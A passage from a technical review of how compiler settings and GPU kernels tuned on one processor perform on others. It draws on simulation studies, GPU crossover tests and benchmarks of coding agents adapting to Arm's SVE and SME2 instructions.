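A second, simpler model from the same study gives an example of a possible reversal that involves the number of instructions the chip can have in progress at once, not the instruction cache. According to the model's coefficients, raising the limit on unrolling from 4 copies to 12 makes mesa, a 3D graphics program, about 11% slower when the chip can have 16 instructions in progress and about 3% faster when it can have 128. The model's average error for mesa was 8.8%, so the slowdown is more credible than the gain.

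Vaswani and colleagues also found that settings can fail to carry over between inputs on the same chip. On the medium chip, the database program vortex ran its main input about 13% slower with settings chosen using a training input than with -O2. A crossover test should therefore use the same inputs on both processors, so that a loss caused by the input isn't attributed to the chip.

Each of these networks works for only one program, whereas the 2009 model could handle programs it hadn't been trained on. Dubach and colleagues' 2008 paper also uses a separate model for each program, but these models predict how well the program would perform on an untried chip after tuning, without identifying which settings to use. These predictions could help someone decide whether a new search is worthwhile.

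To build the model, the researchers ran the program with -O1 on all 200 configurations and used performance counters to pick about 15 that behaved differently. They searched 1,000 settings on each of those and fitted a model to the results. This took about 15,200 simulations per program instead of 200,000. For the remaining 185 configurations, the predicted energy-delay products were within 1.6% of the true values on average. The longer paper used 20 training configurations and reports an error of 3.2% for a related measure that gives runtime more weight.

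These errors are so low partly because speed varied much more between chips than between compiler settings. A chip that was slow with -O1 was usually slow after tuning as well, so its -O1 speed was already a good guide to its tuned speed. Predicting which settings will be best is harder.

### Evidence from real processors

The XScale studies are the most controlled evidence available, but they used a simple chip and a compiler from the 2000s. Modern chips hide some delays by executing instructions out of order, and their larger second cache means that a miss in the nearest cache causes less delay. Compiler flags are also a limited kind of optimisation, since they can't replace an algorithm or redesign a data structure.

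The instruction cache still matters, though. *AI-PROPELLER* (2026) describes a system that rearranges the code of large programs. It tests the system on an Intel Xeon server, focusing on programs where instruction-cache efficiency is critical. The Xeon's nearest instruction cache holds 32 KB, the same as the XScale's, although the Xeon has a 1 MB cache behind it.

*GRACE* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2025) tested tuned settings on two real server processors, an Intel Xeon 8575C and an AMD EPYC 7763. The method builds a collection of LLVM pass sequences and tries them on each new program, using llvm-mca's cycle estimates to judge which are fast. The table gives average speedups over -O3 on two sets of benchmark programs. The middle row is calculated from the results for individual programs.

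| Programs | Intel Xeon | AMD EPYC |
|---|---|---|
| cBench, 26 programs | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| cBench, without the eight largest Intel gains | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| PolyBench, 29 programs | 1.12 | 1.25 |

The eight programs left out of the middle row became 5 to 50 times faster on the Intel chip but at most 1.18 times faster on the AMD chip. Differences in caches or pipelines can hardly explain a fiftyfold gain over -O3, so something may have slowed down the -O3 versions on the Intel machine. Without these programs, the two chips' gains are much closer. The Intel chip gained more on cBench and the AMD chip gained more on PolyBench, so neither benefited more in general.

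No program in the published cBench results ran slower than with -O3 on either chip. This is weak evidence against reversals, because Pan and colleagues included -O3 among the candidates. Two programs, bitcount and gsm, ran faster on the Intel chip but had a speedup of exactly 1 on the AMD chip, which suggests that they fell back to -O3 there. Pan and colleagues also did not search for the best settings on each chip separately, so the transfer loss can't be calculated from their results.

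*AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tuned separately for two chips. Its language-model agents choose LLVM passes, time the result and revise their choices over three rounds. The average speedup over -O3 was 1.043x on an Intel Core i9 and 1.117x on the Arm Cortex-A76 in a Raspberry Pi 5.

The agents increased unrolling for more than 90% of the cBench programs on both chips. They differed more on *vectorisation*, which combines several operations into one instruction. On the Arm chip, they increased one form of it for 42% of programs and reduced it for 26%. On the Intel chip, they increased it for 32% and reduced it for 36%.

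Li and colleagues also measured how similar the pass sequences were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The Intel and Arm sequences had an average similarity of 0.917. Each was more similar to -O3 than to the other, at 0.943 for Intel and 0.930 for Arm. The choices therefore differed, but these scores don't measure whether the differences affected speed. Two searches on the same chip might also produce different sequences. Nobody ran the Arm settings on the Intel chip or vice versa.

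Even a conventional search with 500 attempts per program achieved an average speedup of only 1.057 on cBench on the Intel chip, so a transfer loss larger than that gain would turn the speedup into a slowdown. Tuning can also slow programs down without a change of chip. After three rounds, before any fallback to -O3, the agents' settings still made 6 of the 31 cBench programs slower on the Intel machine on which they had been tuned.

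For individual routines, there are direct comparisons of the same settings on several real chips. Evdokimov (2026) posted measurements of hashing routines on many x86 processors to the mailing list of GNU coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools. For one routine, a flag that aligns code in memory changed the result by more than a fifth on an old AMD laptop chip but by only 1% on an AMD EPYC server chip. A second option, which works around a flaw in certain Intel chips, had no effect on the laptop chip but changed the result by 7% on the EPYC. For a different routine, aligning loops without the workaround slowed the code on the affected Intel chips. Evdokimov concluded that building one program that runs well on a wide variety of chips is "a non-trivial task".

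These results support the finding from the simulated XScales that how well a setting works depends on the chip. They don't show how large the typical loss is on current processors. Measuring that would require crossover tests on several chips.

### Giving the optimiser a description of the chip

Ordinary compilers let users name the target chip, as with GCC's -mtune flag. According to MaskRay (2022), GCC checks that it has a definition for this name, so the flag works only for chips that the compiler's developers have added. The 2009 model instead takes numbers such as the cache size, so it can choose settings for a chip that has no name yet. Chip designers could use it to compare designs before building them.

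The same idea now appears in language models that optimise code. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes a small model that chooses transformations for GPU programs. Its input includes the program, the target hardware and the compiler's configuration, so it can choose different transformations for different chips, unlike a model whose prompt omits the processor.

Such a description is useful only if the training data covers different chips. In the 2009 model, if every training chip had a 32 KB instruction cache, the cache size would add the same amount to every squared distance. The model would then find the same seven neighbours for a chip with 4 KB as for an otherwise identical chip with 128 KB, unless the performance counters differed. Similarly, a language model trained only on a simulated Skylake would not learn what to change for a chip with a smaller cache, even if every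 prompt included the word "Skylake".

A single run on the target processor can fill some of the gaps in its hardware description. The 2009 model handled changes in clock speed and pipeline width, which its hardware description left out, because the counters from its one -O3 run reflected them. Needing this run makes the method less suitable for a chip that the user can neither run nor simulate. On an available chip, one profiling run takes little time compared with a search of 1,000 settings.

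## GPU kernels optimised on one chip and run on others

For graphics processors (GPUs), unlike for CPUs, several groups have taken code tuned on one real chip and timed it on another. Most kernels tuned on one NVIDIA GPU stayed faster than standard code on others, though the gain was usually smaller. Kernels moved between two Intel GPUs were typically a few per cent slower than code tuned for the chip they ran on, but some were several times slower. Copying settings between an NVIDIA and an AMD chip reduced speed by at least 20% and sometimes by more than 90%.

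A GPU *kernel* is a small program for one heavy computation, such as a matrix multiplication. The GPU runs it on thousands of *threads* at once. Small groups of threads execute each instruction together, and larger *blocks* of threads share a fast on-chip memory. The programmer chooses how many threads form a block, how large a tile each block works on and how far ahead to load data. As with tile sizes and accumulators on a CPU, the best choices depend on the chip. A compiler can translate the same source code for many GPUs, so moving a kernel to a new chip usually means recompiling it.

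### What real chips can show about simulated ones

These tests use real chips, so simulator error cannot affect the results. If a kernel tuned on an A100 performs worse than expected on an H100, the cause is the difference between the chips, chance in the tuning search or noise in the timings. Code tuned on a simulated A100 would be affected by the same difference between chips and also by the simulator's errors.

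Real chips are less useful than simulated ones for finding causes, because two real GPUs differ in their caches, memory speed, number of cores and compiler all at once. In simulation, Dubach and colleagues could change one cache size and leave everything else alone. The losses may also differ in size on CPUs. A GPU kernel specifies many things that an ordinary C++ program leaves to the hardware, such as which data sits in the fast on-chip memory, so it has more ways to suit only one chip.

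### A100 kernels on four other NVIDIA GPUs

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels, with speed on an NVIDIA A100 as the reward. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 computations written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. A kernel's speedup is the PyTorch version's runtime divided by the kernel's runtime.

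Getting steady timings without a simulator took a lot of work. The researchers ran each candidate and the PyTorch version in random order for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU. They split the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the groups differed too much, and otherwise took the median. They accepted a speedup above 3x only if it also held on a second A100.

They then ran the 250 finished kernels on four other NVIDIA GPUs. The third column below gives the mean without each GPU's largest speedup, and the last gives the number of kernels that beat PyTorch by more than 1%.

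| GPU | Mean speedup | Mean without the largest | Largest | Median | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (used in training) | 3.12 | 2.65 | 120 | 1.42 | 226 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 2.06 | 114 | 1.18 | 201 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 2.39 | 368 | 1.32 | 218 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 2.13 | 63.7 | 1.34 | 226 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 2.41 | 182 | 1.31 | 215 |

The median speedup is highest on the A100, the chip the kernels were trained on. The typical kernel is 42% faster than PyTorch there and between 18% and 34% faster on the other GPUs. The H100 has a higher mean speedup than the A100, but a single kernel with a speedup of 368 adds 368/250, or about 1.5, to the H100's mean. Without the largest value on each GPU, the A100's mean is higher.

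Speedups in the hundreds probably have little to do with tuning. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version carries out the full multiplication, including the zeros. CUDA-L1's version scales each row of the ordinary matrix instead, which was 64 times faster on the A100 and should be much faster on any chip.

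On the RTX 3090, at least 25 kernels lost the advantage over PyTorch that they had on the A100. Eight of the 250 kernels failed to run correctly on the RTX 3090, so at least 17 ran correctly but were no more than 1% faster than PyTorch. These counts don't distinguish kernels that were slower than PyTorch from those that only matched it.

The comparison between GPUs also depends on how well PyTorch runs on each. When Li and colleagues compared the kernels with PyTorch code optimised by its built-in compiler, the median speedup was 1.72 on the A100, 1.92 on the H100 and 2.04 on the H20. The kernels were the same as before, but the A100 now had the lowest speedup. A high speedup on the H20 may therefore mean either that the kernel runs well there or that the compiled PyTorch code runs poorly.

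Transfer loss avoids this problem because the PyTorch version's running time cancels out. But calculating it requires a native optimum, and Li and colleagues had not yet trained kernels for the other four GPUs. For example, the published results don't determine the transfer loss for a kernel with a speedup of 1.32 on the H100. The loss is 1.06 if training on the H100 would have produced a speedup of 1.4, and about 1.5 if it would have produced a speedup of 2.

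A speedup that shows up on a second chip can still be a measurement error. Early in training, 82 of the 250 kernels started their work in an extra queue that the timer didn't measure, so the average speedup appeared to be 18x. The researchers noticed the error and corrected the timer. If they hadn't, these kernels would probably have looked just as fast on the other four GPUs, because the timer would have missed the same work there.

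*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less consistent results on six NVIDIA GPUs. Several language models and agents wrote the kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. Among correct kernels, the ratio of a kernel's highest speedup on any of the GPUs to its lowest had a median of 2.15 and a maximum of 21.4.

The share of correct kernels that ran slower than PyTorch was 18% on the A100 and 76% on the L20. If the same kernels ran on both, at least 58% of them must have matched or beaten PyTorch on the A100 but been slower than it on the L20. Most had little speed advantage to lose, because the median speedup across all GPUs was 1.0008. Part of the difference may again come from PyTorch, which can use different routines on different chips. The ratio between the best and worst of six GPUs will also usually be larger than the ratio between two picked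 at random.

### A crossover test between two Intel GPUs

*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) reports the crossover test that CUDA-L1 lacks. A language model writes kernels, and the system compiles, checks and times them, then includes the results in the next prompt. It keeps the fastest kernel of each of 64 types, defined by how they use memory, structure the algorithm and coordinate threads. The prompt also describes the target GPU.

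The two chips were the Arc 140V, a GPU built into a laptop processor (LNL in the researchers' tables), and the B580, a separate graphics card. The researchers used 20 KernelBench tasks, each chaining several neural-network operations. Their "hardware speedup" is the same ratio as the transfer loss. The rows below start with the largest loss on the LNL.

| Task (KernelBench number) | Loss of the B580 kernel on the LNL | Loss of the LNL kernel on the B580 |
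|---|---|---|
| Convolution, scaling, minimum (32) | 5.14 | 1.01 |
| Convolution, tanh, maximum (82) | 4.02 | 0.51 |
| Convolution, tanh, average pooling (46) | 2.65 | 1.08 |
| Matrix multiplication, GELU, softmax (99) | 2.03 | 1.04 |
| Convolution, instance norm (17) | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| Matrix multiplication, Swish, group norm (37) | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| Convolution, group norm, max pooling (85) | 1.34 | 0.39 |
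| Convolution, batch norm, scaling (73) | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Matrix multiplication, batch norm, Swish (97) | 1.24 | 0.97 |
| Convolution, HardSwish, max pooling (35) | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Transposed convolution, tanh (5) | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Matrix multiplication, Swish, scaling (59) | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Transposed convolution, Mish, scaling (16) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3D convolution, minimum, softmax (24) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
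| Matrix multiplication, sigmoid, addition (70) | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Convolution, sigmoid, group norm (21) | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| Convolution, ReLU, bias (1) | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| Convolution, GELU, average pooling (67) | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Transposed 3D convolution, average pooling (50) | 0.73 | 1.55 |
| 3D convolution, Mish, tanh (47) | 0.71 | 1.60 |
| Geometric mean | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Median | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The geometric mean is the 20th root of the product of the 20 values, so a loss of 2 and a loss of 0.5 average to 1. By this measure, a kernel from the B580 took 30% longer on the LNL than the LNL's own kernel, and a kernel from the LNL took 4% longer on the B580. A few tasks account for most of the difference between the two directions. Without the three largest losses, the LNL figure falls from 1.30 to 1.07, and the medians are 1.02 and 1.05.

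The largest loss, 5.14, was on a task whose two kernels were almost tied on the B580, at 0.040 and 0.041 milliseconds. On the LNL, the same kernels took 0.454 and 0.088 milliseconds, so the one that was slightly faster on the B580 was about five times slower on the LNL. Timings on one chip may therefore be little help in predicting which kernel will be slow on another.

The smallest value, 0.39, instead arose because the search on the B580 missed a much better kernel. The kernel optimised on another chip took 0.055 milliseconds on the B580, while the one optimised on the B580 itself took 0.141. Searches also missed better kernels, by smaller margins, wherever else a value is clearly below 1.

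Wiedemann and colleagues report that 70% of kernels, when run on the chip they were optimised for, beat the kernel optimised for the other chip, which they take as evidence that the system adapts to the hardware. But in 12 of the 20 tasks, the same kernel was faster on both GPUs. Six of those kernels came from the LNL search and six from the B580 search. In those tasks, chance differences between the searches mattered more than the chip each search ran on.

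Someone who wants to ship one kernel for both GPUs would need to time both candidates on both chips, but would not need to search further. If they picked the better compromise for each task, they would lose at most 27% on either chip relative to the faster candidate, and at most 8% in 18 of the 20 tasks.

### Separating search luck from hardware fit

Another experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues suggests how much luck can affect a search's results. They ran two versions of KernelFoundry on the same 20 tasks, one revising parts of its prompt every 10 generations and the other every 2. The average speedups were almost identical, at 2.539 and 2.542, but on individual tasks the better result was typically 1.3 times the other, and in one case 2.4 times. The change in settings may explain some of this, but two searches that are equally good on average can produce kernels with very different speeds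 for the same task. In the crossover test, the typical gap between native and foreign kernels, whichever was faster, was no larger than 1.3 times.

A simple calculation removes part of this luck. Suppose one search happened to find a better kernel, which is faster than the other by the same factor on both chips. This raises one transfer loss and lowers the other by that factor, so it cancels when the two are multiplied:

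[T(p_B, A) / T(p_A, A)] × [T(p_A, B) / T(p_B, B)]

If the product is above 1, each kernel did relatively better on the chip it was optimised for. For the task with losses of 4.02 and 0.51, the product is about 2.05, so hardware fit matters even though the LNL's kernel performed better on both GPUs. The square root of the product, 1.43, is the geometric mean of the losses in the two directions.

Over all 20 tasks, the product of the two geometric means is 1.35, which gives an average loss of a factor of 1.16 in each direction. The product was above 1 in 15 tasks. If the kernels had no tendency to suit their own chip, we would see 15 or more such tasks by chance about 2% of the time. The kernels therefore do seem to suit their own chip, but the typical effect is much smaller than the largest values in the table. The method can't show which direction has the greater loss, and it assumes that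 a generally better kernel is better by the same factor on both chips.

Running each search five times per chip would give a clearer answer, because each task would then have ten kernels to time on both GPUs. The spread in speed among the five B580 kernels on the B580 would measure how much results vary by chance between searches, and the gap between the two groups of five would measure the effect of optimising for a particular chip. The fastest of five would also be a better estimate of the best speed achievable by optimising on the chip itself, so fewer values would fall below 1.

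The cost is modest. Wiedemann and colleagues estimate that one search costs $5.74 in model fees with OpenAI's o3-mini and $17.34 with GPT-5.4. Five searches on each of two chips for 20 tasks make 200 searches, which would cost about $1,150 with o3-mini or $3,470 with GPT-5.4, plus GPU time. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes a similar system that uses 15 seeds per task on a single type of GPU, so repetition on this scale is feasible. A cheaper first step would be to retime kernels from earlier searches, since KernelFoundry stores every kernel it generates. A kernel that was not the fastest on the LNL might be the fastest on the B580.

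### From a newer AMD chip to an older one

*AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of kernels for AMD GPUs, developed at AMD. Many of the kernels use HIP, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA language. To check whether the optimisations suited only one chip, the developers took HIP kernels optimised on the MI325 and ran them on the older MI250. They report a speedup of 1.68 on the MI250 and conclude that the kernels "retain substantial gains".

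The figure averages only the ten best correct kernels, so it doesn't show how many of the others became slower than the original on the MI250. Liu and colleagues don't give the speedup of these ten kernels on the MI325, so one can't tell how much of the gain carried over to the MI250. They also didn't optimise kernels on the MI250 itself, so the transfer loss is unknown. The test does show that some optimisations carry over between two generations of AMD GPU. For Triton kernels, they mention similar trends on the MI325 and the newer MI350 but give no figures.

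### Between NVIDIA and AMD

In *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) tested how kernel settings tuned for one vendor's GPU perform on another's. They wrote one Triton kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, and left settings such as the tile size and the number of threads open. They spent up to 24 hours compiling and timing different settings for each of two GPUs, an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI250.

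Running each GPU's best settings on the other reduced performance by at least 20%, which is a transfer loss of at least 1.25. In the worst case, settings from the MI250 ran on the A100 at 7% of the speed of the A100's best settings, a transfer loss of about 14. Some settings didn't work at all on the other GPU.

Luck in the search matters much less here than in KernelFoundry. Both searches chose from lists of settings for the same kernel, with 450 settings for one workload on the A100, whereas a language model can write any number of different kernels and may never produce the best one. This probably explains why no settings tuned on another chip beat those tuned on the chip being tested.

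The same Triton source code performed well on different GPUs when its settings were tuned for each one. It ran at between 78% and 230% of the speed of attention libraries that experts had written for that vendor's chips. But developers often ship kernels with fixed settings. Ringlein and colleagues found that only 16 of the 131 Triton kernels in three popular collections of language-model software used automatic tuning.

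*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD moved the training of Meta's recommendation models from NVIDIA's B200 to AMD's MI350X. Two of the most important kernels, GDPA and HSTU, were variants of attention. Each has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model. The table gives the speedup from tuning the kernels for the AMD chip.

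| Kernel | Before tuning | After tuning | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPA, forward | 1.47 ms | 0.59 ms | 2.5 |
| GDPA, backward | 3.67 ms | 2.17 ms | 1.7 |
| HSTU, forward | 45.0 TFLOP/s | 144.8 TFLOP/s | 3.2 |
| HSTU, backward | 60.2 TFLOP/s | 72.6 TFLOP/s | 1.2 |

The last column is roughly the transfer loss of the untuned kernels, if we treat the tuned version as the native optimum. After tuning, both kernels ran faster on the AMD chip than on the B200, so the chip itself didn't cause their slow speed before tuning. Not all of the gain in GDPA comes from a better fit to the chip. One change replaced a mathematical function with an approximation that needs less computation, which might have helped on the B200 too.

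Zhang and colleagues trace the slow start to a few specific differences between the chips:

- **Thread groups.** NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in groups of 32 and the MI350X in groups of 64, so a kernel written around the number 32 may leave part of the AMD chip idle.
- **Loading ahead.** Recent NVIDIA chips have a unit that fetches data in the background, and kernels do well with four to seven loads under way. The MI350X has no such unit, and about two worked best, because more take up on-chip memory without hiding much delay.
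- **Separate caches.** The MI350X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own second-level cache. If neighbouring tiles end up on different chips, they can't share cached data, so the researchers reordered the tiles to keep neighbours together.

The same design also slows *atomic operations*, which let many threads safely update one number in memory, because the MI350X's eight chips may have to coordinate each update. One of Meta's kernels checks a long list of table positions for errors, and every thread that finds an error adds to a shared counter. When 10% of the positions were wrong, this kernel took 9.0 milliseconds on the MI350X. The researchers changed it so that each block of threads adds up its own errors and then updates the counter once, which cut the time to 2.1 milliseconds.

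How much this matters depends on how many errors the input contains. With no errors, no thread accesses the counter and the original kernel doesn't have to wait, so a crossover test on clean data would not have revealed the problem. As the share of errors rose from 0 to 20%, the original kernel became 8.5 times slower on the MI350X and 3.3 times slower on the B200.

### Moving the search instead of the kernel

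Several systems avoid the transfer loss by optimising again on the new chip. *KernelClaw* (2026) reports on a group of agents that ran all 15 rounds of optimisation separately on an NVIDIA A40 and an RTX 4090. On KernelBench's single operations, the speedup over PyTorch was 5.86 on the A40 and 5.48 on the RTX 4090. On whole networks, it was 1.81 and 1.71. The optimiser therefore works about equally well on both GPUs. Each GPU ran only the kernels optimised on it, so these results can't show whether a kernel tuned on one would work as well on the other.

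Zhang and colleagues built a model called Origami that calculates which tile size to use for a matrix multiplication, instead of running a full search. For each candidate size, it estimates how long the arithmetic and memory traffic would take, using figures such as the chip's cache sizes and memory speed, and picks the size with the lowest total. This takes microseconds. On the MI350X, its choices achieved 93% of the performance of exhaustive tuning on average, a loss of about 1.08. The researchers expect that adapting it to another chip would mostly mean replacing the hardware figures. The method relies on the regular structure of matrix multiplication, so it wouldn't work for every kernel.

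### Which kernels kept their speedup

Wiedemann and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between kinds of kernel, from a retest of older kernels. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had published kernels from its AI CUDA Engineer system, with speedups on an H100. Wiedemann and colleagues timed 40 of them on an RTX A6000. Half perform a single operation, and the other half are *fused* kernels, which perform several operations in one go.

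| Kernels | H100 | RTX A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations, average speedup | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Single operations, faster than PyTorch | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Fused operations, average speedup | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| Fused operations, faster than PyTorch | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The single operations lost their entire average gain, while the fused ones kept theirs. Separate operations write their results to main memory and read them back for the next step. A fused kernel can skip many of these transfers, which saves time on any GPU. A single operation such as a sigmoid, which transforms each number in a list, has to read and write every number once. PyTorch's version already does only that, so the operation can be sped up only by finer tuning. The sigmoid kernel was 11% faster than PyTorch on the H100 but took almost twice as long as PyTorch on the A6000. Different teams measured the two sets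 of timings using different software, so the chip may not explain the whole change.

Fusion didn't always preserve a kernel's speedup. Of the five fused kernels that include a matrix multiplication, four lost between a quarter and just over half of their speedup on the new GPU, and two of those became slower than PyTorch. The speed of matrix multiplication depends heavily on tile sizes, and PyTorch normally uses an NVIDIA library with routines for each chip. A kernel with fixed tile sizes is therefore being compared with code adapted to the new GPU.

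Su, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *CUDA-L2*, a follow-up to CUDA-L1, that strategies for matrix multiplication "rarely transfer across GPU architectures". Their kernels target only the A100, where they beat the best of up to 100 routines from NVIDIA's library by 11.4% on average. A transfer loss of 1.114 on another GPU would cancel a gain of that size. That loss is smaller than any Ringlein and colleagues measured between vendors, and smaller than the average of 1.16 between the two Intel GPUs.

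## Coding agents moving to new instruction sets

A coding agent can time its code on a new chip and revise it, but a finished kernel, such as those CUDA-L1 and KernelFoundry produced, stays the same. Several 2026 benchmarks test how well agents adapt when both the instruction set and the microarchitecture change. With feedback from the new chip, agents did well with instructions that resemble older ones. Most did badly with Arm's recent matrix instructions, and one agent wrote slower code when it had newer instructions to choose from.

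### Arm's vector and matrix instructions

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark from 99 kernels in four open-source projects. The agent starts from plain C++ loops. It can compile its code, time it on the target chip and list the machine instructions the compiler produced, with a limit of 40 such tool calls per run. It doesn't see the input sizes used for the timings. Its score is the runtime of an expert's kernel divided by the runtime of the agent's fastest correct kernel, both on the same chip. A score of 1 means the agent matched the expert, and 0.5 means its kernel takes twice as long.

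Arm's Neon instructions work on short vectors of a fixed width, such as four 32-bit numbers. Arm later added SVE, which lets the same program use whatever vector width the chip has, and then SVE2, which adds more vector instructions of the same kind.

SME2 requires a different style of programming. The program switches the processor into a separate *streaming mode* and collects its results in two-dimensional *tiles* of numbers inside the chip. One instruction multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and adds the products to a tile. In this mode, a vector on Apple's M4 holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, so one instruction does 256 multiplications, compared with four for Neon.

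Feedback made a large difference on the established instructions. On Amazon's Graviton3, which has SVE, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.58 without the tools and 2.3 to 2.6 with them on kernels from ncnn, a library that runs neural networks on phones. No agent matched KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned library, on average, and the best score there was 0.70. Agents generally scored lower where the expert's code was better optimised, so a high score can also mean that the expert's code was weak.

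### From SVE to SVE2 and SME2

Huang and colleagues measured adaptation by dividing an agent's score on the newer instructions by its score on the older ones. The SVE2 comparison uses eight loops where the expert's code needs SVE2-only instructions. The SME2 comparison uses six KleidiAI kernels, each run three times.

| Model | SVE2 score ÷ SVE score | SVE score, KleidiAI | SME2 score, KleidiAI | SME2 ÷ SVE | Final SME2 kernels that use tiles |
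|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.05 | 0.436 | 0.562 | 1.29 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.258 | 0.266 | 1.03 | 5 of 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.94 | 0.464 | 0.213 | 0.46 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.95 | 0.213 | 0.091 | 0.42 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | – | 0.178 | 0.073 | 0.41 | – |

The move to SVE2 barely changed the scores. SVE code also runs on a chip with SVE2, so an agent doesn't have to use the new instructions. GLM-5.3 used them in only three of its eight final kernels and still kept 94% of its score.

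On SME2, three of the five models lost more than half of their score, while the two Claude models kept theirs. Sonnet's ratio stayed near 1 because its SVE kernels were already about four times slower than the expert's. It used the tiles about as often as GLM-5.3 and scored only slightly higher on SME2. Opus used the tiles in most of its kernels, but its SME2 score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.20) that the increase to 1.29 may be due to chance.

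These ratios don't measure transfer loss, because the expert code used as the baseline also changes with the chip. Suppose an agent's kernel takes 200 microseconds on the old chip and the expert's takes 100, giving the agent a score of 0.5. On the new chip, the agent's kernel takes 100 microseconds and the expert's takes 25 because it uses the matrix unit. The agent's score falls to 0.25 even though its code became twice as fast.

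The chip also changed, from the Graviton3 to the M4. On the Graviton chips, agents received counts of cycles, instructions and cache misses along with the timings. The lack of these counts on the M4 may explain some of the drop.

### One agent learning to use the tiles

In one SME2 run, Opus had to multiply matrices of 16-bit BF16 numbers. Its first attempt with the matrix instruction didn't compile because the code collected scattered data in streaming mode, where the chip can't do that.

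| Tool calls | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Timed the plain loops | 0.004 |
| 3–7 | Tried the matrix instruction, with one compile error and two wrong results | – |
| 8–9 | Corrected the masks that select which numbers to multiply | 0.370 |
| 10–11 | Used four tiles instead of one | 0.799 |
| 12–29 | Found faster ways to arrange the data before multiplying | 0.935 |

The compiler error and failed checks helped the agent use the instruction correctly, and the timings then helped it make the kernel fast. By the end, arranging the data took more time than the multiplications, and the agent used ordinary Neon code to speed up the arranging.

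On the same task, Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed with older vector-style code and scored 0.06 and 0.05. Their kernels took 17 to 20 times as long as the expert's. If the expert's kernel approximates the optimum for the new chip, this is roughly the slowdown from reusing the older technique there, although some of the gap may come from flaws unrelated to the choice of instructions.

### Why newer instructions lowered the score

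Huang and colleagues also kept the chip fixed and changed only which instructions the agent could use. On the M4, GPT-5.6-luna attempted 20 KleidiAI kernels three times at each level. The last four columns count the kinds of instructions in the 60 final kernels from each level.

| Instructions allowed | Score | Neon | Streaming SVE | Tiles | Plain C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon only | 0.141 | 59 | – | – | 1 |
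| Neon and streaming SVE | 0.059 | 1 | 25 | – | 34 |
| All, including matrix tiles | 0.085 | 23 | 17 | 0 | 20 |

Additional instructions can't make the best possible kernel slower, because the Neon version still works. A perfect optimiser would therefore score at least 0.141 at every level. The agent scored less because, when streaming SVE became available, it almost completely stopped using Neon, which it could use well. Its streaming kernels ran at 37% of the speed of its Neon-only kernels. When it couldn't get streaming code to compile or pass the checks, it often used plain C instead.

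The score partly recovered with all instructions available because the agent returned to Neon more often. Tile code did not contribute, since the agent wrote it only twice in 60 runs and neither version passed the checks.

The prompt may explain part of this behaviour. It required agents to stay on the target instruction set rather than fall back to an older one, so an agent that avoided Neon was partly following instructions. Without that rule, the drop might have been smaller.

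GPT-5.6-luna was also one of the weakest models in the SVE tests, so a stronger model might not lose speed in this way. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, only on the Graviton4. There, its kernels made llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, process prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

The same experiment on the Graviton4 showed the same pattern, but milder. GPT-5.6-luna scored 1.105 with Neon only, 0.953 with SVE added and 1.101 with SVE2 added. About half of the drop with SVE came from runs in which the agent never got its SVE code to pass the checks and went back to code without vector instructions.

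### Documentation and warnings

Giving GPT-5.6-luna programming notes for SME raised its score on the M4 from 0.083 to 0.130, and compile errors fell from 102 to 54. Among its 20 best kernels, the number using Neon rose from 7 to 14, while the number using streaming SVE fell from 6 to zero. The agent did not write better SME2 code, and the notes seem to have helped mainly by getting it to avoid instructions it couldn't use well. Its score with the notes was still slightly below the 0.141 it achieved when it could use only Neon.

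Adding a list of common SME2 mistakes to the prompt, with examples of failures, doubled the score to 0.167, although 5 of the 20 kernels became slower. The new score is slightly better than the Neon-only result, but the expert's kernels were still about six times faster. Huang and colleagues do not break down the gain by type of instruction.

Arm's documentation did not help the agent with SVE, which it already used well, and the score fell from 1.074 to 0.997. Correct general information about a chip therefore does not always help an agent.

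### Architectures with little public code

*CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models without giving them feedback. The models wrote 106 standard linear algebra routines for an Intel Xeon and for Kunpeng, a Chinese server processor based on Arm. They also wrote 20 other kernels for Kunpeng and for Sunway, the processor in a Chinese supercomputer. Sunway programs have to divide the work between a control core and 64 computing cores, and manage data movement themselves. The table gives the share of first attempts that were correct.

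| Model | Linear algebra, x86 | Linear algebra, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Sunway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 49% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
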